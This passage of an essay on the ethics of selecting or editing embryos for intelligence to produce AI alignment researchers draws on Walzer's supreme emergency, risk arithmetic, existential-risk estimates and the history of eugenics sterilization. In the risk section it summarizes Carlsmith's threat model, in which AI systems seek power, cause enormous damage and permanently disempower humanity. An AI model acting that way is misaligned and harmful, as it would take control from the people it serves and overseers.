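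Parents who edit an embryo for intelligence have to answer to an individual in a way that parents who merely select an embryo do not. *Affecting future individuals* (2021) considers parents who have an embryo with a genetic disease and can treat it, leave it untreated or decline to implant it. If they decline, no person exists who could complain. Once they decide to implant it, there will be a particular person whose life goes better or worse depending on what they do first. A man who became ill because of a botched edit could truthfully say that he would otherwise have been healthy.

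This contrast might not hold for the methods that could produce large gains. If a laboratory made 150 edits in stem cells and then grew eggs or sperm from those cells, the resulting children would owe their existence to the programme, as would the children of repeated selection. The non-identity problem would therefore apply to them as well.

Parfit thought it would be worse to bring about the less happy of two possible lives even if nobody was harmed, so he did not conclude that such choices are always acceptable. The puzzle also does not refute Kant, because a couple who conceived a child to sell as a servant would wrong the child even if the child's life was worth living. The puzzle applies only to the choice of embryo. Parents who put heavy pressure on a daughter harm her in the ordinary sense, because the same girl could have been raised more gently.

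### A child conceived to make AI safe

Donating cord blood happens once and places no burden on the donor, whereas alignment research would take up a career. Adam Nash had done what his parents hoped for before he was two months old. A child conceived to make AI safe would still be preparing at 20 and might work on the problem until old age. Under the European chairman's test about existing children, her parents could properly give a clever twelve-year-old good mathematics teaching and tell her why some people fear AI, but they could not assign her to the subject for life. Having chosen her embryo would not give them any greater right to do so.

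The plan also depends on what she decides. Doctors can collect cord blood whatever the baby turns out to be like, but an adult has to be willing to work on alignment. This is partly reassuring, because the plan can succeed only if she adopts its purpose as her own, and a person who has freely done that is no longer a mere means to it. But the plan's dependence on her choice also gives her parents a motive to influence what she wants. Parents who believed that everyone's survival depended on her career would find it hard to let her choose it freely, whereas parents who needed only her cord blood would have no reason to care whether she preferred music to mathematics.

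Judges allow a child to donate to a sibling partly because the donor will benefit from the sibling's company, and the American Academy of Pediatrics requires a close relationship between the two. A child conceived to become an alignment researcher would mostly be helping strangers, though she would also be helping herself, since an AI that destroyed humanity would kill her too. Her case would in a sense meet the HFEA's original rule that the embryos must be at risk from the same condition as the sick sibling, but choosing an embryo for intelligence would not remove that risk, as choosing a healthy one does.

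The HFEA also required that the family had explored all the alternatives, which is a harder condition to meet. The alternatives to enhanced researchers include a halt on AI and better funding for today's researchers, and nobody has exhausted either.

The case for saviour siblings rested on a known child who would probably live if the transplant went ahead. The chance that one more clever child would prevent a catastrophe is tiny, though the number of lives at stake is enormous. If 10,000 enhanced people together lowered the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, they would save 20 million lives on average, or 2,000 each, though almost all of them would save nobody. Someone who reasons by averages could say that the duty to allow such births is 2,000 times stronger than in Charlie Whitaker's case. But the 2,000 comes from a series of guesses, whereas Charlie's doctors had experience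 with transplants. Sheldon and Wilkinson could put the burden of proof on their opponents because the benefit was well established, and advocates of the emergency argument cannot yet do the same.

A child selected for intelligence is better placed than a saviour sibling in one respect, because she can use her intelligence for her own ends, including ends her parents dislike.

### Parents who want a clever child anyway

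For that reason, many parents might want the same embryo without any thought of AI. Benson-Tilsen's "motivational firewall", which keeps the fear of AI out of parents' decisions, relies on this. Similarly, governments pay for schools partly because the economy needs engineers, but a mother who sends her son to school for his own good is not treating him as a means to economic growth. If parents want a clever child for the child's sake, and ask no more of him than other parents ask of their children, the instrumentalization objection has little force against them, whatever other people hope the child will do.

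Parents usually have mixed motives, so it is better to look at cases where the child's good and the social purpose favour different embryos than to ask parents why they chose. Suppose one embryo has the highest predicted IQ but a slightly raised risk of anorexia, while another is predicted to be healthier but to have an IQ a few points lower. Parents thinking only of the child would probably choose the healthier one. If they chose the other because the world needs geniuses, they would be sacrificing some of the child's good to the social purpose, and the objection would apply in full. Likewise, a company that gave mathematical ability more weight in its score and health less, because alignment research needs mathematicians, would be using the children as means even if the parents were not.

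If the parents would have chosen the same embryo without the danger from AI, they escape the objection, but the danger does not help justify their choice and only the supplementary claim remains. Anyone who wants parents to conceive children they would not otherwise have had, or to accept risks they would not otherwise accept, needs the overriding claim, of the kind governments have made in wartime.

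### The burden of expectation

Good intentions at conception may not protect the child from other people's hopes. Newspapers wrote about Adam Nash, and the first strongly enhanced children would attract far more attention. Sheldon and Wilkinson respond to the worry about a saviour sibling's feelings by comparing her with a sister born into the same family without matching tissue. They suggest that the matching child might be proud of having saved her brother and would have his company, while the other might learn that she had disappointed her parents and would grow up in a bereaved family.

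Tissue tests are nearly always right, so a child selected by one almost never disappoints, but predictions of intelligence are often wrong. According to Howard Gardner's website, Simone and Malcolm Collins, who invested in Bootstrap Bio, said that the embryo they had chosen as their fifth child was in the 99th percentile for its chance of exceptionally high intelligence. Even if a score predicted 19% of the variation in IQ, as Nucleus claims for its own, a person at the 99th percentile would have an expected IQ of about 115. Going by the score alone, that person's chances would be about 1 in 70 of an IQ above 145 and about 1 in 8 of an IQ below 100.

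The bioethicists Arthur Caplan and James Tabery, quoted on Gardner's website, worry about children whose parents expect them to live up to a future the parents have bought. According to the website, parents preoccupied with IQ may also keep a child from exploring anything beyond the parents' own aspirations. These are reasonable predictions, but nobody has yet tested them on children selected for intelligence, the oldest of whom are still very young.

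The closest evidence comes from parents who raised ordinary children for a purpose. The philosopher James Mill educated his son John Stuart from the age of three to carry on the work of reforming society. At 20 the son asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, realized he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted for months. He recovered, partly by reading poetry, which his education had neglected. He later became one of the most influential reformers of his century, though he revised much of what his father had taught him.

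The Hungarian psychologist László Polgár is a happier example. He set out to show that parents can make geniuses, and trained his three daughters in chess from early childhood. Judit Polgár became the strongest woman player in history, and the sisters have generally spoken well of their upbringing. But people remember the Mills and the Polgárs because the children succeeded, and we rarely hear from children who failed at the task their parents set them.

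Alignment would be a harder task to inherit than chess or reform. A chess player can win tournaments and a reformer can see a law changed, but an alignment researcher might work for forty years without knowing whether any of it helped. Even if the plan succeeded, most of an enhanced cohort would contribute little, because a few people usually make the decisive discoveries. Parents could lighten the burden by telling their children that they owe the world nothing, but they would have to mean it, even if a very able child chose to study medieval poetry or work at an AI company.

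## Wartime bombing and the overriding of rights in an emergency

Parents who had an embryo edited in the hope that the child would make AI safe would expose her to dangers that doctors would not normally accept for a healthy child. To defend them, an advocate needs the overriding claim, which is that the danger to everyone permits an act that would otherwise be wrong. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of when a danger is great enough to permit such an act. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he asked whether Britain was right to bomb German cities in the Second World War.

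### The decision to bomb German cities

Soldiers at war may attack one another, but Walzer holds that they may never aim at civilians, who have done nothing to lose their right to life. Britain kept to this rule at first. In June 1940 the air force ordered its crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, it told them to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 their orders were to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the raids could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

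When Britain decided to bomb German cities in late 1940, France had surrendered and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had entered the war. Bombers were Britain's only means of striking Germany itself. They could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the crews who attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer thinks the bombing may have been defensible at that time, because a Nazi victory seemed close and its consequences would have been immeasurably awful.

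Walzer thinks the bombing stopped being defensible by the summer of 1942. That July, Churchill said that German losses in Russia, together with American manpower and munitions, had opened other possibilities. The raids continued, and most of the civilians they killed died after that. Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers, argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths overall. Walzer answers that even if Harris was right, saving other lives did not justify deliberately killing innocent people once defeat no longer threatened.

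### Walzer's conditions

Walzer took the term "supreme emergency" from Churchill. In a supreme emergency, leaders may override the rights of innocent people, provided the danger is grave and close and they have no other way to avert it.

The danger has to be something like the massacre or enslavement of a people. Military defeat is not grave enough, since most defeated countries lose only territory, money or prestige. Walzer was inclined, "though not without hesitation and worry", to say that a threat of this kind to a single nation would be enough. The danger of an AI killing everyone would clearly be grave enough.

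Walzer's example of acting before the danger is close enough is Britain's mining of neutral Norway's waters in April 1940, which Churchill had urged. Churchill had already called Britain's position a supreme emergency, but the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and British leaders were hoping for a quick victory. Walzer concludes that leaders may do what is necessary to defeat an enemy like Nazism, but may not violate the rights of innocent people merely to reduce the risks of fighting it.

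This distinction is a problem for the emergency argument, because its defenders talk about lowering the risk from AI by about a percentage point. They could reply that bombing Germany also only improved the odds. But in the case Walzer defends, the chance of defeating Germany would fall drastically without the bombing, and nobody claims that humanity's chances would fall drastically without enhanced children.

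Since a leader can never be sure that the bombing is necessary, Walzer describes the decision as wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". He says the leader must study the case, take the best advice and look for alternatives. Walzer declines to assign probabilities, but he says the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was. He insists that a leader who wagers rightly has still committed a crime and must accept the guilt.

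Embryo editing would be a less certain and much smaller wrong than a bombing raid, because nobody would intend to hurt the child and she might come to no harm. But a bomber could reach Germany the same night, whereas an edited child could do nothing about AI for about twenty years and might then choose to do something else.

### Objections to the exception

Many critics fear that people would claim the exception too easily. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), writes that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia would lead to the massacre of Serbs. He finds this argument implausible but thinks Walzer's theory leaves room for it. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether a country's enemies could use the same exception. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, argues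 that the early British raids were terrorism by Walzer's own definition, although Walzer condemns all terrorism. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer, arguing that he limited the exception tightly and that it is consistent with the rest of his views.

The worry that people will claim an emergency too easily applies to AI too. An AI company's chief executive could say that a reckless rival will build superintelligence unless his company builds it first, and that this emergency excuses him from testing his own systems properly. Anyone who thinks the danger from AI permits risky experiments on children needs to explain why it does not also permit him to neglect that testing.

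Bellamy also argues that Britain faced such a stark choice in 1940 only because of what the air force had decided twenty years earlier. Its first head, Hugh Trenchard, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy's army and the air force's was to defeat the enemy nation. Another officer, John Slessor, lectured in the early 1930s on attacking supply lines and headquarters instead, and American bombers later attacked supply lines very effectively before the D-Day landings. If Slessor's view had prevailed, Churchill's government would have had other options. The bombing of cities also did not do what its planners had promised, since German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942.

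This objection does not show what Churchill should have done in 1940 with the air force he had, but it is better against the emergency argument for enhancement, whose advocates have decades to create alternatives. A government that can wait twenty years for children to grow up can spend those years building inspectorates, treaties and research institutes that would make enhanced children unnecessary.

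The philosopher Brian Orend proposes that leaders who break the rules in a supreme emergency do wrong but deserve to be excused, much as we might excuse a terrified man who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that British leaders were not acting out of terror, since they discussed the bombing in committees and had time to weigh the alternatives. Panic would be an even weaker excuse for the organizers of an enhancement programme that lasted for decades.

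Primoratz keeps the exception but makes it much narrower. He would allow it only to prevent the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. He also objects that Walzer's wager gives too little weight to the people whose lives the leader is wagering. In his view, leaders may attack civilians only if they have very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will. The danger from AI, if real, would be severe enough to qualify for Primoratz's exception. But enhancement would fail his requirement for strong reasons, because the evidence that enhanced people would avert the danger is a chain of guesses.

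### Where the threshold lies

Walzer's exception is a version of threshold deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results than the alternatives. Immanuel Kant held an extreme form of this view and endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. A threshold deontologist holds that rights may not be violated for ordinary gains but may be when enough is at stake. For example, a threshold deontologist might say that it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand.

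It is hard to explain why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, any fixed number also gives strange results near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a bomb hidden in a building threatens 999 people. An agent may not torture an innocent person to find the bomb, but if the agent first led one more person into the building, the torture would become permissible and would save all 1,000. Similarly, someone who wanted enhancement to be permissible would have a reason to let the danger from AI grow.

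Some philosophers prefer a sliding threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong. This suits enhancement better, because it would be odd to require as grave an emergency for slightly raising a child's risk of illness as for killing a civilian. But a sliding threshold comes close to weighing harms against benefits, with extra weight for the harms we cause ourselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics see this as a collapse into consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

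### When the wrong is only probable

Rights are also hard to apply when nobody knows whether an act will violate them. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) gives an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes in *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a skier who intends to kill, but never one who is unaware of the danger, and you cannot tell which kind these two are.

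Suppose you decide that you may shoot if the chance that a skier is innocent is below 10%, and that the chance is 6% for each. Then you may shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.116,

or 11.6%, so you may not shoot both. If you could kill both with one bullet, the rule would forbid a shot whose effects are the same as those of two permissible shots.

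Abandoning the limit does not help. Huemer (2010) shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that if any chance of punishing an innocent person made a conviction wrong, no court could convict anyone. If the rule applied only when the court was certain the person was innocent, it would almost never apply. Similarly, a rule against exposing a future child to any risk would forbid all pregnancies, and a rule that forbade only harm sure to occur would permit almost any experiment on an embryo.

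Some philosophers reply that the limit should apply to each person separately, so that you may shoot both skiers because the risk of wronging either one is small enough. Huemer objects that this allows an agent to expose many people to risks just under the limit, even if some of them are sure to suffer. An enhancement programme would do that. If 10,000 edited children each had a 1% chance of serious harm, the risk to each child might fall under the limit, but the organizers would know that about 100 would be harmed.

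Governments accept this kind of arithmetic when they build roads or run courts. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that "works to her advantage". A child who takes a small risk from traffic also gains from roads. An edited child might gain from being more intelligent, but if her parents accepted a greater risk than her own benefit could justify, because humanity needed her, the system would work to everyone else's advantage and not hers.

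Another approach is to multiply each harm by its probability. If killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 1,000 people die, a 1% chance of killing one is as bad as letting ten people die. This avoids the puzzle of the skiers, because two small risks add up. It also answers Walzer's reluctance to calculate, since an advocate can multiply probabilities by lives, as Benson-Tilsen does, and count a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people as 8,000 lives. The result depends heavily on where the probabilities come from.

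### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity vary widely. The AI safety leaders in the February 2026 survey gave a median of 25% before 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reported a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median was 5%, or 10% when the question asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The safety leaders are a self-selected group, and most of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not reply.

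The Forecasting Research Institute used a more careful method. In a 2022 tournament, it asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records to debate their estimates for months. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the forecasters, and the debate barely narrowed the difference. These figures may be lower than 25% partly because extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control and AI has advanced a great deal since 2022.

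Joe Carlsmith tried to derive a figure from an explicit argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that each of six things would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had:

- it becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act on its own at a dangerous level (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build it (80%);
- making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people want to use (40%);
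- some of the unsafe systems seek power and cause enormous damage (65%);
- the damage grows until humanity permanently loses power (40%);
- that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together,

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He later raised the total to more than 10%. Laying out the steps lets critics see where they disagree, but small changes in each step's probability have a large effect on the product. Putting each step at 90% gives 53%, and putting each at 50% gives 1.6%.

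Nobody can test these numbers against experience, because humanity has never built AGI and no one would survive an extinction to record it. They are the considered opinions of informed people, and the highest median is about 65 times the lowest.

### How much a cohort would reduce the risk

Suppose that the annual hazard of AGI is 5%, so that the chance that the threat is still ahead when the cohort is working is 23%. Suppose also that the cohort then averts the catastrophe 5% of the time. The risk falls by

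0.226 × 0.05 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. If the annual hazard is 10%, the chance that the threat is still ahead is only about 5%, and the risk falls by about a quarter of a point. The success rate of 5% is an assumption. The reductions grow in proportion, so a rate of 20%, the low end of the early supporter's guess, would make them four times as large.

Both results assume that AGI is certain to end in catastrophe unless the cohort prevents it. If the chance is lower, the cohort is less likely to prevent a catastrophe and more likely to cause one that would not otherwise have happened, for example by making AI systems more powerful before anyone knows how to control them. The table treats the survey medians as the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, which is only roughly right because they also allow for AGI never arriving. The last column shows the share of good outcomes the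 cohort would have to turn into catastrophes to cancel its benefit.

| Chance that AGI ends in catastrophe | Fall in risk if the threat is still ahead 23% of the time | Fall in risk if it is still ahead 5% of the time | Rate of spoiling good outcomes that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (close to Yudkowsky and Soares) | 1.07 points | 0.22 points | 95% |
| 25% (AI safety leaders) | 0.28 points | 0.06 points | 1.7% |
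| 5% (AI researchers) | 0.06 points | 0.01 points | 0.26% |
| 0.38% (tournament forecasters) | 0.004 points | 0.001 points | 0.02% |

People who think that catastrophe is nearly certain have almost nothing to lose by trying enhancement. If the risk is 25%, as the safety leaders estimate, enhanced people would have to be at least three times as likely to avert a catastrophe that was otherwise coming as to cause one that wasn't. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether they would be, so Benson-Tilsen's own doubts are a better guide than any figure in the table.

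If the programme made AI companies or governments hurry, it would do harm even in futures where AGI arrives too early for the cohort to help. With a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 23% chance that the threat is still ahead, the expected benefit disappears if announcing the programme raises the risk by 0.28 percentage points, or about 1 in 350. With a hazard of 10%, an increase of 1 in 1,700 is enough.

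### Vast stakes and tiny chances

If we ignore the harms, a fall of 0.28 points is equivalent to saving about 23 million lives, and even the smallest reduction in the table, 0.001 points, is equivalent to saving about 70,000. A threshold of about 1,000 lives would therefore permit the programme whichever estimate of the danger was right.

That should worry its advocates, because the same multiplication permits much worse acts. Dividing 23 million lives among 10,000 enhanced people gives 2,300 lives each. A threshold deontologist who set the limit at 1,000 lives, and who accepted expected lives in place of actual ones, would have to allow somebody to murder an innocent person so that one more enhanced child could be born. Walzer's leader, by contrast, was responding to an enemy who was winning.

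Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses a figure of 10¹⁶ for the lives that an existential catastrophe would prevent. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. On that calculation, almost any act with a slight connection to human survival would be permissible, including using force against people who oppose enhancement.

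Ignoring very small probabilities would not fully solve the problem. People insure their houses against risks of 1 in 350, so the larger figures in the table would still count. Ignoring small probabilities would also bring back the problem of the two skiers in another form, because the chance that any one of 10,000 children would help might be too small to count, even if the chance for all 10,000 together was well worth counting.

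David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written extensively against large claims for reducing existential risk, disputes both the number of lives at stake and the probabilities. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that a high risk can make survival in this century less valuable than it seems. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and each century humanity survives has the same value, v. The expected value of the future is then 4v. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to 5v. Because the risk in later centuries remains, the gain is the value of one century, not millions. The gain is the same whatever the constant risk is.

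Advocates reply that if alignment is solved permanently, the risk in later centuries falls and a long future follows, a view Thorstad discusses as the "time of perils". This dispute matters less to the emergency argument than it might seem, because the lives of the eight billion people alive today are enough to pass any reasonable threshold.

His doubts about the probabilities matter more. He argues that the leading estimates of existential risk rest on far less evidence than their influence suggests. The danger from AI could still be large, and a government would be foolish to ignore it because experts disagree about its size. But the case for enhancement depends on whether enhanced people are more likely to help than to do harm. Both chances are small, and the uncertainty about each is larger than the difference between them. A calculation that could come out positive or negative cannot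 justify exposing a particular child to a known risk.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom also considers what a very dangerous invention would justify. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. As an example, he imagines that nuclear weapons were easy to make from glass, metal and a battery, so that any angry person could destroy a city. He argues that such a world could survive only with far more effective policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone, or far stronger global government.

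Bostrom's essay supports part of the emergency argument, because it explains why societies cannot always wait for a disaster to learn from it. Benson-Tilsen fears that somebody could design AGI with ordinary computers, which would make it what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. But more intelligent people would also make discoveries faster, including dangerous ones, and the remedies Bostrom examines are changes to institutions.

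The hypothesis also describes a danger that has no end. Britain's supreme emergency lasted about two years, and Walzer could name when the ordinary rules applied again. If the mere possibility of a fatal invention were an emergency, those rules would be suspended permanently.

### Embryo selection and risky editing

Embryo selection can go ahead without an argument for overriding rights. The parents choose among embryos that already exist, the test changes no genes, and the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that the choice harmed the child. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life will object to discarding the others, but they have the same objection to ordinary IVF. The remaining objections concern misleading advertising, unequal access and pressure on children to perform. These are serious matters for regulators, but they do not become rights violations simply because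 the trait is intelligence, so a defender of selection can weigh them against the benefits.

Appealing to an emergency would also not help the case for embryo selection, because a gain of a few IQ points would hardly affect the danger from AI. But if a government pressed people to select their embryos, it would be overriding parents' rights and would need a justification like Walzer's.

Editing an embryo for intelligence is different because a mistake could injure the child. Walzer's ban on attacking civilians does not apply directly, since the injury would be an unintended side effect. For side effects, he holds that soldiers must take positive steps to protect civilians, in addition to having good intentions. Bellamy quotes him: "if saving civilian lives means risking soldiers' lives, the risks must be accepted." The equivalent for enhancement would be for adults who fear AI to volunteer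 for experiments themselves, and to accept a delay while researchers made editing safer, before anyone exposed a child to it.

An advocate who trusts expected values would refuse to wait. In Benson-Tilsen's model, taking ten years instead of five to make the methods ready adds about 0.04 percentage points of risk, assuming an annual hazard of 1%, a 5% chance that the cohort succeeds, and catastrophe in a quarter of AGI arrivals. That is equivalent, in expectation, to losing 3 million lives. If the extra five years of study cut the chance of serious harm among the first 10,000 children from 5% to 1%, they would spare 400 children.

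The appeal to emergency favours haste only if haste works. If haste visibly injured a group of children, governments would probably ban the method for years. Suppose that haste saves five years if all goes well, but that a scandal would leave the method ten years behind the careful programme. Then haste loses time on average if the chance of a scandal is above one in three. Given the errors that current methods make with a single edit, the chance of a scandal after 150 edits seems higher than one in three.

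Risky editing can therefore be justified only in an emergency, and the danger from AI does not meet Walzer's conditions for one. The danger is grave enough, but without a long halt in AI development it is too close for edited children to help, and during such a halt it is no longer close. Other means are available, including the halt itself and experiments on consenting adults. Primoratz would add that nobody has strong evidence that the children would succeed.

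Laboratory work on donated embryos, followed by animal studies, can also be justified without an emergency, because it exposes no child to harm. If this research eventually made editing about as safe as ordinary conception, parents could defend editing on the same grounds as selection. They would need to appeal to an emergency only to justify editing a child before then.

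## The fear of hereditary decline and the sterilization laws

For about a century before 1940, many doctors, scientists and politicians believed that the hereditary quality of their nations was declining. The belief helped to persuade governments to sterilize hundreds of thousands of people, and in Germany it prepared the way for the killing of disabled patients. Critics of embryo screening often cite this history. It is a harder case for the emergency argument than the bombing, because the danger to Britain in 1940 was clear once the German army had reached the Channel, while the predicted decline in ability did not appear when researchers looked for it.

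### Degeneration

The French psychiatrist Bénédict Morel published a treatise on degeneration in 1857. He thought that alcohol, bad food, foul air and vice damaged parents in ways their children inherited, and that the damage grew with each generation. In his typical sequence, the first generation was nervous and intemperate, the second had hysteria or epilepsy, the third went insane, and the fourth had severe intellectual disabilities and could not reproduce.

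Morel believed that degenerate families died out, so they could hardly overrun a nation. Later writers shared his alarm but argued that natural selection had once removed weak people before they had many children, and that medicine and charity now kept them alive to multiply. Richard Lynn, a modern defender of this view, begins his history of it with Morel in *Dysgenics* (1996). Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, proposed encouraging gifted people to have more children and discouraging others as a remedy. He named it eugenics in 1883.

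### The army's rejected recruits

Britain had trouble finding fit soldiers for the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. The general Frederick Maurice claimed that of every five men who wanted to enlist, only two were still effective soldiers after two years. In September 1903 the government appointed a committee of officials to investigate, chaired by the civil servant Almeric Fitzroy. The committee's original instructions, according to Hansard's *Committee on Physical Deterioration*, were to investigate allegations that "certain classes of the population" were deteriorating, as shown by the number of recruits the army had rejected.

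The rejections could not show a decline, because they reflected only the condition of men who volunteered over a few years, and the army mostly attracted men with poor prospects elsewhere. To show a decline, somebody would have had to measure similar men a generation earlier.

The *Fitzroy Report* (1904), by the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration, covered overcrowding, alcohol, food and the conditions in which children grew up. According to a summary in the Manawatu Standard, *The Physique of Britishers* (1904), the committee found no evidence of widespread progressive deterioration, but it did find considerable numbers of people in bad physical condition, mainly in the slums. The committee blamed bad housing, drink and poor feeding, along with children's smoking and too much tea.

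Some readers went on believing in the decline. "Report on Physical Deterioration", in *The Churchman*, cited a witness who said that farm labourers used to carry heavy loads of corn up ladders and now seldom did. It concluded that, "whatever be the rate or extent of this deterioration", nobody could dispute that the country should stop it.

The alarm nevertheless did some good. In 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals, and from 1907 it required them to inspect schoolchildren's health. These measures were worthwhile whether or not the nation's health was declining, because the children were hungry and ill, but sterilization had no justification apart from the feared decline.

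### Race suicide and the menace of the feeble-minded

In 1901 the American sociologist Edward Ross used the phrase "race suicide" for the fear that Americans of old Protestant families were having too few children while immigrants had many. President Theodore Roosevelt took up the phrase and scolded couples who chose to remain childless. His remedy was to urge people much like himself to have children.

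Others focused on the "feeble-minded", an official label for people thought to have a mild intellectual disability. Doctors and magistrates also applied it to many people who were merely poor, badly schooled or unmarried and pregnant. The psychologist Henry Goddard, who brought the first modern intelligence test to America, described a family he called the Kallikaks in a popular 1912 book. He claimed that a Revolutionary War soldier had founded two lines of descendants, a respectable one with his wife and another with a feeble-minded barmaid. Of the barmaid's 480 descendants, he classed 143 as feeble-minded. His assistants had diagnosed many of them, including people long dead, from neighbours' recollections.

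Campaigners called people classed as feeble-minded a menace because they supposedly filled the prisons and poorhouses and had large families. Goddard mainly wanted to house them in institutions, but that was expensive. Sterilization took a single operation, after which the institution could release the person. Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and the Supreme Court ruled on sterilization in 1927. In 1928 Goddard withdrew much of what he had said, admitting that most of the people he had classed as feeble-minded did not need to live in institutions.

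### Carrie Buck

Virginia's 1924 law let the heads of certain state institutions have inmates with supposedly hereditary mental conditions sterilized. Its sponsors wanted a test case and chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. Her foster parents had sent her to the state's colony for "epileptics and feeble minded" after she became pregnant. She later said that a relative of theirs had raped her.

The state argued that Carrie, her mother and her baby were all feeble-minded. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), the evidence against the two women was a single crude test that did not measure general intelligence, and the evidence against the eight-month-old baby was a nurse's vague impression. Carrie's own lawyer helped the state's case with cross-examinations that insulted her. Harry Laughlin, the leading American campaigner for sterilization, gave an expert opinion on the family without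 meeting them.

The Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the order to sterilize her. In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) accepted the facts as the legislature and the lower courts had stated them and praised the law's procedures. He reasoned that in wartime "the public welfare may call upon the best citizens for their lives", so it would be strange if it could not demand a smaller sacrifice from people who already weakened the state, to keep society from being "swamped with incompetence". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes.

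Holmes's comparison with war makes sterilization look like a small demand, but it depends on an emergency that he did not establish. He gave no estimate of how many incompetent people there were, whether their number was rising, or how far the law would reduce it. A conscript risks his life against an enemy that has attacked or may soon attack, and he usually regains his freedom when the war ends, whereas Carrie Buck permanently lost the ability to have children.

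Walter Berns raised a deeper objection in *Buck v. Bell: Due Process of Law?*. Once we grant that the state may demand a person's life, he wrote, tyrants and logicians can conclude that it may demand any lesser sacrifice. He answered that free governments recognize greater evils than death. A state's right to send a man into battle does not give it the right to torture him or choose his wife, so we cannot rank all sacrifices on one scale and let the state demand any that falls below death.

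The comparison with vaccination is also weak. The case Holmes cited upheld a five-dollar fine for refusing a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak. Lawyers, Guns & Money adds that sterilization is far more intrusive, and that the danger it was meant to prevent is comparable to smallpox only if one already believes that incompetent people are about to swamp society.

Holmes also wrote that people often did not feel that the operation was a sacrifice. Surgeons sterilized Carrie's younger sister Doris soon afterwards and told her they were removing her appendix. She and her husband tried for years to have children and learned the truth only in old age. Carrie's daughter Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died of an illness at eight.

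According to Teaching American History's introduction to the case, 31 states eventually ran sterilization programmes, many of them copying the language of the Virginia law. They sterilized almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. North Carolina's programme continued until 1977.

### What sterilization could have achieved

Britain had similar fears but never passed a sterilization law. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the Eugenics Society, which campaigned for voluntary sterilization, tried to win over doctors and members of parliament with a single number.

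Most geneticists then assumed that mental deficiency came from one recessive gene, meaning that a person had the condition only if both parents passed on a faulty copy. Suppose that a fraction q of all the copies in the population are faulty. A child then has a chance of q × q of inheriting two. If none of the affected people have children, the fraction falls only slightly, because healthy carriers have most of the faulty copies. After n generations it is

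q ÷ (1 + n × q).

If a recessive condition affects one person in 100, a tenth of all copies of the gene are faulty, and only a tenth of those faulty copies are in affected people. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, who supported eugenics, calculated that sterilizing every affected person would take 22 generations to make the condition ten times rarer. The next tenfold reduction would take 68 more generations and the one after that 216 more, or about 8,000 years in all.

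The statistician Ronald Fisher disputed some of Punnett's assumptions in 1924. For example, he pointed out that affected people were more likely to have children with one another than Punnett had assumed, which would make sterilization more effective. He also showed that Punnett's own assumptions implied a fall of 17.4% in the first generation. The formula gives the same figure, with q falling from 0.1 to 0.0909. Both men's arithmetic was correct, but each presented the result that suited his case.

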